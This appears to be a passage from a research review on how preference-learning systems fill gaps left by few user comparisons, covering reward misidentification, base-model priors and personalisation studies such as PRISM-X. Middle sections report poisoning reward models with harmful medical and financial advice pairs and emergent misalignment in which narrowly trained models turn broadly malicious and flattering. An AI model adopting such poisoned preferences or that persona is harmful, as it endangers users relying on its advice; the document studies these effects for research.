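The edits helped in three of the four cases, and the small loss for films could be due to chance. They helped most after a few choices and less as choices accumulated. The language model's dimensions made a larger difference than the edits, but that difference was measured against random dimensions, which are easy to beat. For films, the ten dimensions along which the options varied most, chosen statistically, predicted choices about as well as the language model's named dimensions.

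In all four cases, participants preferred the profiles that included their edits, even when removing inferences from film profiles hadn't made them more accurate. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rule predicts what they will choose. People may like a profile because they just edited it, or they may be describing the taste they wish they had.

Other evidence suggests caution about asking users to confirm rules. Handa and colleagues asked readers to rank the features of news articles by importance and found that these rankings were a poor guide to what the readers actually preferred. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that most people will agree with an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy" without having considered what it implies. Their agreement may also depend on wording, such as whether a rule for an AI is phrased as "be honest" or "do not deceive".

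Showing users what a rule would produce may work better than showing them the rule alone. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites earlier work in which users revised their criteria as they inspected outputs. The email user might accept "stick to facts and keep feelings to a minimum" when reading the rule by itself, then change it after seeing the condolence note.

A system can also test a correction before adopting it. The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) monitors how often its rules fail and asks the user for more information when failures seem to come from a gap in the rules. It keeps revised rules only if they are at least as accurate on the cases it has already handled. For the email user, this check would catch a correction that makes the supplier emails worse, but not one that makes condolence notes worse if the assistant has never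 written any.

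## Experiments on what fills the gaps that comparisons leave

The email assistant will write a condolence note even if none of the user's answers bear on it, in which case something else determines what the note is like. To find out what, researchers can give the same comparisons to different systems, or simulate a user whose preferences they know and look for behaviour that departs from those preferences.

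### Robots that learned from scratch

Systems without a pretrained language model can also fill gaps in surprising ways. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks from random weights to learn rewards for simulated robots. One robot arm had to reach a target, another to feed a person with a spoon, and a third to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each comparison, a program chose the run with the higher true reward.

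The runs came from well-trained robots that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, so their performance ranged from competent to very poor. The researchers compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 runs, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They then trained new robots to maximise the learned reward. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of held-out comparisons that the learned reward predicted correctly, and the second is how often the new robot succeeded at the task.

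| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 94% / 4% | 96% / 5% | 97% / 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89% / 6% | 96% / 44% | 98% / 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 87% / 0% | 92% / 0.3% | 93% / 1% | 97% |

In every case, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than a robot that did the task well, so the failures came from the learned rewards and not from how the robots trained on them.

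The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In most of the compared runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the rules "closer to the mouth is better" and "further back is better" ranked its positions in the same order. Only a spoon behind the head distinguishes the two rules, and few of the runs included one. The network learned a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved back, when it should have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth.

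The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Among the compared runs, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The reaching robot spun faster than any robot in those runs, so even this small weight produced a large score.

Held-out comparisons from the same kind of runs as the training data can't reveal these errors. Training a robot on the learned reward can expose them, because it searches for the highest-scoring behaviour and easily ends up with behaviour that the training data doesn't cover and whose reward the network overestimates. An email assistant that had learned only "shorter is better" from supplier emails would fail in the same way on a condolence note.

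More comparisons helped the feeding robot a lot and the other two very little. Even the largest set covered only 324 runs, all generated in the same way. Larger networks didn't reliably help either. In one test, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on familiar behaviour but less closely on the behaviour the new robot arrived at. Mistaken answers made the robots' performance collapse, even though test accuracy stayed high. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues spent 50 rounds adding comparisons that included the robot's latest behaviour. The robots still did poorly, although such comparisons ought to expose a spoon behind the head.

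A simulated running robot was an exception. Its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward still scored bad running higher than good running. With 7,140, it scored them about equally, and with 52,326, it scored good running higher. The scratching robot also improved drastically once the researchers gave the network an extra input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched properly. The network's original inputs contained enough information to work this out, but it had failed to learn the concept from comparisons. A pretrained language model starts with many concepts, so the result may depend on which model a developer starts from.

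### Same comparisons, different random seeds

The smallest change a developer can make to a base model is to pretrain it again with a different random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model. The copies differed only in their starting weights and in which sample of the same web text they saw. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy on the same comparisons, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

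The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they correctly predicted 71.4% of held-out choices between summaries and 69.2% of choices between an assistant's replies, with a standard deviation across models of less than one percentage point. The researchers then took the response that each reward model scored highest in a batch of new responses. Other reward models from the same pretrained copy gave that response a lower score, and reward models from different copies scored it lower still. With 16 responses in the batch, two reward models from different copies gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Some of those responses were probably about equally good, but the disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to maximise one of the rewards.

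Averaging can cancel some of these accidental differences. When a larger reward model judged the summaries, those picked by a single reward model beat those from the original system 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that started from the same pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that started from different copies raised it to 90%.

However, averaging reward models can't remove an assumption they all share. In the data on assistant replies, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so people's choices gave no obvious reason to favour lists. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model on the learned rewards, lists rose to roughly half of its responses under three of the five reward models, and under the average of all five. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour came from the user.

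### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues made a larger change, from one developer's base model to another's. They began with ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Because a reward model can score any reply, they could search the models' vocabularies for the one-word answers each scored highest. For statistical tests, they used 54 versions of their question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used psychologists' word lists that separate agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" or "success") from communion (relationships, as in "love" or "family").

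When ranking answers to "the best thing", the Llama-based models placed agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. For "the worst thing", both differences reversed. This suggests that the models respond to what the words mean, since a model that simply favoured the word "love" would rank it highly for both questions.

The difference is one of degree, since the Llama-based models also rated love highly. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

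Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so this comparison can't isolate the base model's effect. But the same leanings appear in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models assign to these words before they are made into reward models, and even before they are trained to follow instructions. Across all 21 pairings of several Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, the difference was in the same direction, and it generally grew with model size.

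In the controlled runs, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same pairs, using either 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from one collection or 77,000 from another. In the 77,000-pair run, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 training steps, and then stayed much the same for the remaining 5,500. The models moved towards each other, as scores for words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma version and scores for words such as "families" rose in the Llama version. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

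The preference was harder to train away in a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. It favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama hadn't narrowed after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a clear difference between their Llama and Gemma versions, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve much of the base model.

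These experiments differ from the email user's situation in several ways. Most of the tests used one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer ones. The models in the controlled runs were small, and nobody trained an assistant on the resulting rewards to see whether it behaved differently. Even the smallest run used 13,000 pairs. The gap was widest with the least training, so five ordinary comparisons would probably leave nearly all of it in place, but this is an inference.

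### A thousand pairs about one subject

A small, consistent set of comparisons can change a reward model a great deal. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports an experiment on two strong public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. Their developers had trained them on 26 million comparisons, and in the researchers' tests the models always scored sound advice higher than harmful advice.

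The researchers trained them further on 1,000 pairs about medicine or 1,000 about personal finance. In each pair, the answer labeled as preferred gave plausible but harmful advice. In one pair, a parent described a two-year-old's first seizure. The preferred answer said there was usually no need to rush to hospital, and the rejected one said a doctor should see the child that day. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. The table shows how often the Llama-based model then preferred the harmful answer in new pairs written by a different language model.

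| Subject of the new pairs | Before | After politeness pairs | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

Training on medical advice alone also largely reversed the model's preferences about home safety, law and sport. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions and varied greatly by topic. After training on the financial pairs, the model preferred the harmful answer 68% of the time when someone wanted to make money quickly, but only 3% of the time when asked which historical figures to invite to dinner. Its score on a standard safety benchmark fell by only 7 to 11 points. The model had apparently learned a preference for plausible bad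 advice more than a preference for harm in general.

The control is the more worrying result for an ordinary user. Someone who picks the politer of two sound medical answers isn't asking for harmful advice, but the model trained on such choices preferred it 22% of the time. Puri and Prakash suggest this happened because the politer answers, like the harmful ones, also tended to be vaguer and more reassuring.

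After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 harmful pairs, the Llama-based model still preferred sound advice more than 90% of the time, but its average margin for it had already fallen from 37 points to 8 or 9. The politeness pairs eventually reduced the margin to 3. Narrow training of any kind seems to push the model's scores closer together, which makes it easier for some other feature of the answers to determine which one the model prefers.

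These were mostly single training runs on two reward models from one developer, and language models wrote all the pairs. A thousand pairs is also far more than five. But the experiment shows that a small dataset can make large changes.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The person who supplied the harmful medical labels might want sound advice on everything, harmful advice on medicine only, or harmful advice on everything. A thousand medical pairs nearly rule out the first possibility. The other two predict exactly the same medical answers, so the pairs don't change their relative odds. If the model then also ranks bad financial advice above good, that generalization comes from its prior, regardless of how the user would have answered a question about finance.

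Research on language models suggests why the prior often favours the broader description. In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about a single field. Asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

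They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to see what had changed inside the model. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained versions suppressed them.

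Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that makes the training examples more probable. This also brings out the character's other traits. In another test, they rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in one field. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, but this training also made the model broadly misaligned. They conclude that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In GPT-4o, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

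Whether the examples all push in the same direction seems to matter as much as how many there are. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad for health advice, but only once three quarters were bad for code. Consistency may help explain why Puri and Prakash's 1,000 harmful pairs, which all pushed the same way, changed so much, while tens of thousands of general-purpose pairs only narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma.

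Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared trait before any narrow training. Nadaf gave one Qwen model identical texts and told it that the speaker was either reckless or careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked the directions of activity behind this difference during training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the model without this training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it didn't produce a model that gave bad advice on one subject and good advice on the rest.

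The origin of such traits is less certain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. These stories may have helped to form the trait, but training on the documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The models did reliably become misaligned when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content.

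If the email user picks five short, unsentimental drafts, the model might imitate a familiar character, perhaps a brisk executive who also bargains hard, never apologises and keeps condolences to a line. All of the user's email would then change after five answers. The extent of the change would reflect how many traits the model associates with brevity, though it could be mistaken for a good understanding of the user. If the character happens to fit the user, these associations help, because five comparisons then settle much more than they could on their own. But only further evidence from the user can show whether it fits.

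### Measuring the model's share

An assistant's behaviour may not divide into a percentage that comes from the model and a percentage that comes from the answers, and another of Puri and Prakash's experiments shows why. They used direct preference optimisation to train two ordinary language models on the same 1,000 harmful medical pairs, then measured how often each model gave a higher length-adjusted probability to the harmful answer in a new pair.

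| Base model | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 66.8% | +42.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 30.0% | +7.5 points |

Training on the pairs changes the score by 42 points for Llama and 7.5 for Qwen. The two models differ by 2.3 points before training and 36.8 after it, so most of the final difference comes from the combination of these pairs with a particular base model. The answer also depends on what we measure. When models trained in this way wrote their own replies to open-ended questions, none of the 800 replies was misaligned.

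Each experimental design captures a different part of the model's contribution. Changing the random seed, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, gives a lower bound because it captures only chance variation. Replacing Llama with Gemma also captures differences in the text and methods the two developers used, but it doesn't separate those causes and misses everything the two models have in common. Tien and colleagues could detect even a shared error because they could check against the true reward, which nobody has for a real user.

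*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) isolates the effect of pretraining data in small models trained on artificial tasks. The experiment varied only how much of the pretraining data showed an unwanted version of the tasks, then gave every model the same brief training on that version of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the share of the change that spread elsewhere rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the models saw more of the unwanted version in pretraining, but pretraining made little difference for an easy task. Pretraining may therefore matter most when the new behaviour is difficult to learn from the new data alone.

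Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict the spread in advance. They used a model's internal activity as it read a question, before any narrow training, to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers would be after that training. This figure doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the internal activity also reflects the question, and some questions may invite bad answers from almost any model. The remaining variation includes the effect of the training data, chance, and whatever their method missed.

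The email user's developer could make both changes on a small scale by swapping the base model and reversing the user's five answers, then compare the four resulting condolence notes. If the notes differ only between the models, the user's answers didn't affect them. If all four are alike, the developer still can't conclude that the user would approve, because both models may have made the same assumption.

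## Studies of real users with few comparisons each

Most people who use an AI system make very few comparisons. In a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users, more than nine in ten users made fewer than five. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) combined this data with PRISM to create PersonalRewardBench, which tests how well a system predicts a person's choices from their earlier ones.

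PRISM contains more data per person. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries first described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two responses to rate at each turn. Ryan and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs. Four ratings give up to six pairs, which together carry at most 4.6 bits because four responses have 24 possible orders.

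Much of this data says little about individual taste, so Ryan and colleagues filtered it in three steps.

| Pairs and users left after each step | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 pairs, 1,004 users | 52,580 pairs, 1,294 users |
| Keep questions that leave room for taste | 3,927 pairs, 353 users | 26,663 pairs, 734 users |
| Drop pairs on which five models all agree | 1,338 pairs, 131 users | 16,705 pairs, 720 users |

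For the second step, GPT-4o-mini judged whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. After all three steps, the median user had 7 pairs in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM, where the pairs came from about five conversations. A system learns from roughly the first half of each user's conversations, is validated on the next fifth and is tested on the rest. For a typical Chatbot Arena user, it learns from three or four pairs, fewer than the email user's five, and is tested on about two.

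The last step selects pairs on which models disagree, and people may not disagree on the same pairs. Some of the remaining pairs reflect real differences in taste, but others are near-ties or careless choices that no system could predict, so the highest possible score is unknown. The filter also removes most cases where everyone wants the same thing, so a gain on this benchmark overstates how much personalisation would help with ordinary requests.

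### Asking the same people two years later

Predicting recorded choices is one thing, and writing responses that a person prefers is another. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the second by inviting PRISM participants back about two years later. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries. Each of them compared four systems without knowing which was which:

- **Unmodified:** Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as released.
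- **Pooled training:** the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- **Personal training:** the same model after a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each participant.
- **Prompting:** an 8B or 70B Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt.

The personal code consists of ten vectors that the model processes before the conversation, as if they were words. Every participant's code blends the same ten components, and only the proportions differ, much like the user weights in the learned preference spaces above. The prompts all contained demographic details, such as age and employment, and some also included the participant's own description of a good AI and GPT-4o's summary of their past conversations and choices.

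Participants went through four rounds. Three used the topics from the original study, which were anything the participant liked, their values, and something controversial. The fourth used a new topic, emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one opening message, picked the best of four responses, talked with all four systems for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the systems.

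| System | Chosen as best first response | Against the unmodified model (95% interval) | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | 59% (57–62%) | +5.8 points (4.5 to 7.1) |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | 57% (54–60%) | +4.3 points (3.0 to 5.7) |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 44% (41–48%) | −3.6 points (−4.9 to −2.3) |

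The third column, calculated from the study's odds ratios, is the chance that someone would pick that system's first response over the unmodified model's if those were the only two choices. Ratings run from 0 to 100.

Both kinds of training clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing the individual, since pooled training achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings. In a direct choice between first responses, people would pick the personally trained model over the pooled one about 53% of the time (interval roughly 50% to 56%), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance once Kirk and colleagues corrected for multiple testing. After the full conversations, the two models' chances of ranking first didn't differ clearly, though participants still rated the personally trained one 1.5 points higher. Asked what they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription,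 participants offered 43 cents more for the personally trained model and 33 cents more for the pooled one than for the unmodified model.

Participants also picked the response that felt most personalised to them, and this ranked the four systems in the same order. The pooled model's responses felt more personal than the prompted model's, even though the pooled model had no information about the person and the prompted model did. A user's feeling that an assistant understands them is therefore poor evidence that it has learned anything about them.

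The trained models did better partly because their responses were longer. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 262 for the prompted ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personally trained model still had a significant advantage over the unmodified one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more, so individual data may have done more than lengthen responses. The adjustment also removed much of the prompted models' disadvantage, so the profiles may have hurt mainly by making responses shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so prompting a leading model could work much better.

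The trained models were also more specific, more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. People rated responses with each of these three traits higher even after the adjustment for length, and specificity mattered most. Short-term choices reward both warmth and agreement, even though someone who picks the warmer of two answers may not want an assistant that always agrees with them.

The two years between the studies probably don't explain the small personal margin. When participants saw their old descriptions of a good AI, 92% said they still agreed with them. The advantage of training was about the same for emotional wellbeing as for the three familiar topics. This is mildly encouraging for the email user's condolence note, although it mostly reflects the effect of training on everyone's choices.

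### Simulated users get the averages right

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers often use a language model to simulate them, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with PRISM's participants. PRISM-X tested this practice by giving GPT-4o each returning participant's demographics, self-description and wishes for AI. GPT-4o then ranked the systems, either after reading the participant's four conversations or after holding four of its own.

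The simulated overall scores for the four systems closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. But the first version put pooled training ahead of personal training, reversing the small difference that matters most for personalisation. The simulated individual rankings were much less accurate than the overall scores.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of systems in the same order |
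|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

The last column counts a tie as half a match. The first row compares two answers that the same person gave in the same sitting, so it shows how much a person's judgements vary with how the researcher asks.

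The result in the third row is even weaker than it looks. The odds ratios for the final rankings imply that always guessing the personally trained model would have identified the participant's favourite about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better after its own conversations, even with a profile of each person.

The simulated users also behaved differently from the people they were modeled on. They often restated details from their profiles and agreed with whatever the assistant said, which real participants rarely did. They preferred safe subjects such as remote work, while real people also brought up abortion and immigration. In the second version, GPT-4o ranked whichever system came first in its input as best 44.9% of the time, and whichever came last 7.2% of the time. People had only a slight bias towards the last position.

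GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators trained to imitate real users may do better. Still, these results suggest that a study with simulated users can show that one method is better overall without showing that it serves each person's taste. Such a study may also make personalisation look easier than it is, because a simulated user who keeps repeating their profile reveals much more per message than a real user does.

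### Predicting choices people have already made

SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues tested on PersonalRewardBench, first prompts a language model to generate a possible explanation for each of a user's choices. It keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices, condenses them into a description of the user, and selects the most informative past pairs. The description and the pairs then go into the prompt of a model that predicts new choices.

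*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read three of the user's past choices, describe what the user seems to want from the current request, write weighted criteria and score each response against them. Training rewards the model for predicting choices correctly and for writing criteria that match the user's stated preferences.

The table compares both methods with versions that have no information about the user. The judge is only prompted, while the reward models were trained on thousands of choices by the same population.

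| Method and comparison | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, 70B judge | 56.7% → 62.0% | 54.4% → 57.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, 70B reward model | 71.5% → 72.2% | 63.5% → 63.4% |
| P-GenRM, 8B, against an ordinary reward model | 67.2% → 72.7% | 63.3% → 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 70B, against an ordinary reward model | 71.1% → 73.4% | 63.4% → 66.2% |

SynthesizeMe improved the judge, but the personalised judge still did far worse than a reward model that reflected the population's taste and used no information about the individual. Adding SynthesizeMe to that reward model made almost no difference. The Chatbot Arena figures are imprecise because the test had only 89 users. The 95% intervals in Ryan and colleagues' results extend about four or five points either side of each estimate.

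P-GenRM's gains are larger, but some of them may come from reasoning in writing before it scores a response, which the ordinary reward model doesn't do. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the 8B version only the preferences of eight similar users, and none of the user's own. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. The model still reasoned in writing, so the user's own choices apparently mattered. Averaging 16 sets of criteria for the user with eight from similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

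On Chatbot Arena, the 8B version scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one choice, it did worse than a reward model given no information about the user, although it could in principle have ignored that choice. Three is therefore a reasonable setting for this system on this test, but not a general minimum for learning what someone wants.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions that people posted online, each with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those requirements and one that avoided them. Despite the similar name, the benchmark contains no choices between responses by the users themselves. Human annotators rated both answers as generally good, but gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the second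 about 1.5.

Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and no other model beat it. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal requirements overlap with what makes any answer good. When given the user's list of requirements, Gemini got 98% to 99% right. The same model had written the answers from that list, so a high score was expected, but the result shows that a model can apply a person's wishes when given them.

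Working out those wishes from a user's history was much harder. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separately trained model first turned that history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

### Better predictions need not mean better answers

None of these accuracy figures measures whether users would be happier with a personalised assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B assistant with P-GenRM and had language models rate how well its responses fit the user. Its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for a 70B model without this training. But PRISM-X casts doubt on how well language models can judge for a particular person. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train an assistant with an ordinary reward model for comparison, so we can't tell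 how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

Ma and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers. They used six reward models in two ways, to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model. Another language model scored the results against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. For accuracy on the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts results in practice, but with only six models, even 0.37 could easily be chance. The least accurate of the six, with accuracy between 49% and 59%, led to the second-best answers in both uses.

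### Why the personal gains are small

Perhaps people mostly want the same things. The success of pooled training in PRISM-X supports this, as does the strength of ordinary reward models on a benchmark designed to contain disagreement. SynthesizeMe's descriptions of users also suggest it, because they fit strangers almost as often as the users they were written about. GPT-4o-mini judged that the 70B model's description matched the user's own stated wishes 56% of the time and a randomly chosen stranger's about 46% of the time.

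Agreement may be only part of the reason, because a pooled model can also learn from what people ask. If people who ask about religion tend to prefer gentle answers, the model can answer those questions gently without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as before, in which case the pooled model was already partly personalised. The email user's request is less informative, because two people who ask for a reply to a late supplier may want very different emails.

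The data may also be too sparse and too noisy. SynthesizeMe improved by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional Chatbot Arena comparison, which suggests that more comparisons would have helped. It didn't improve in the same way on PRISM, and Ryan and colleagues think this is because the extra comparisons there often came from longer conversations on the same topic. Variety may therefore matter more than the number of comparisons. People's inconsistency also limits every method. In PRISM-X, participants who rated and ranked the same four conversations gave different favourites nearly a third of the time.

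But some methods fail to use the information available. Ma and colleagues' reward models did worse with a user's history than without it. With the 70B judge, SynthesizeMe's description alone reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 53.7% on Chatbot Arena, while the selected past choices alone raised it to 62.0%. P-GenRM gained more from three choices than SynthesizeMe did when added to a reward model. These results suggest better methods could learn more from the same few answers, but don't show how much more.

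Finally, the outputs may not differ in ways that people care about. In PRISM-X, both trained models started from the same 8B model and were instructed to keep answers to about 50 words, which leaves little room for individual taste. UserAlign's human trial offered people candidates written for different interests and found much larger gains over a default answer. However, those people had also just made their choices about the same request, so the range of outputs may not be the only reason for the larger gains. In Ma and colleagues' study, the outputs in each pair differed in exactly what the person had asked for, and a model given the requirements almost always chose correctly.

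PRISM-X gives the most weight to shared preferences, because it is the only study here in which people judged new answers against those from a strong version trained on everyone. It can't rule out that the personal code was too weak to change the answers much. A more direct test would give each participant answers written with their own code and answers written with a stranger's. If the two sets were nearly identical, the method or the model would be at fault. If they differed and people liked both equally, the system would have learned differences that didn't matter to them.
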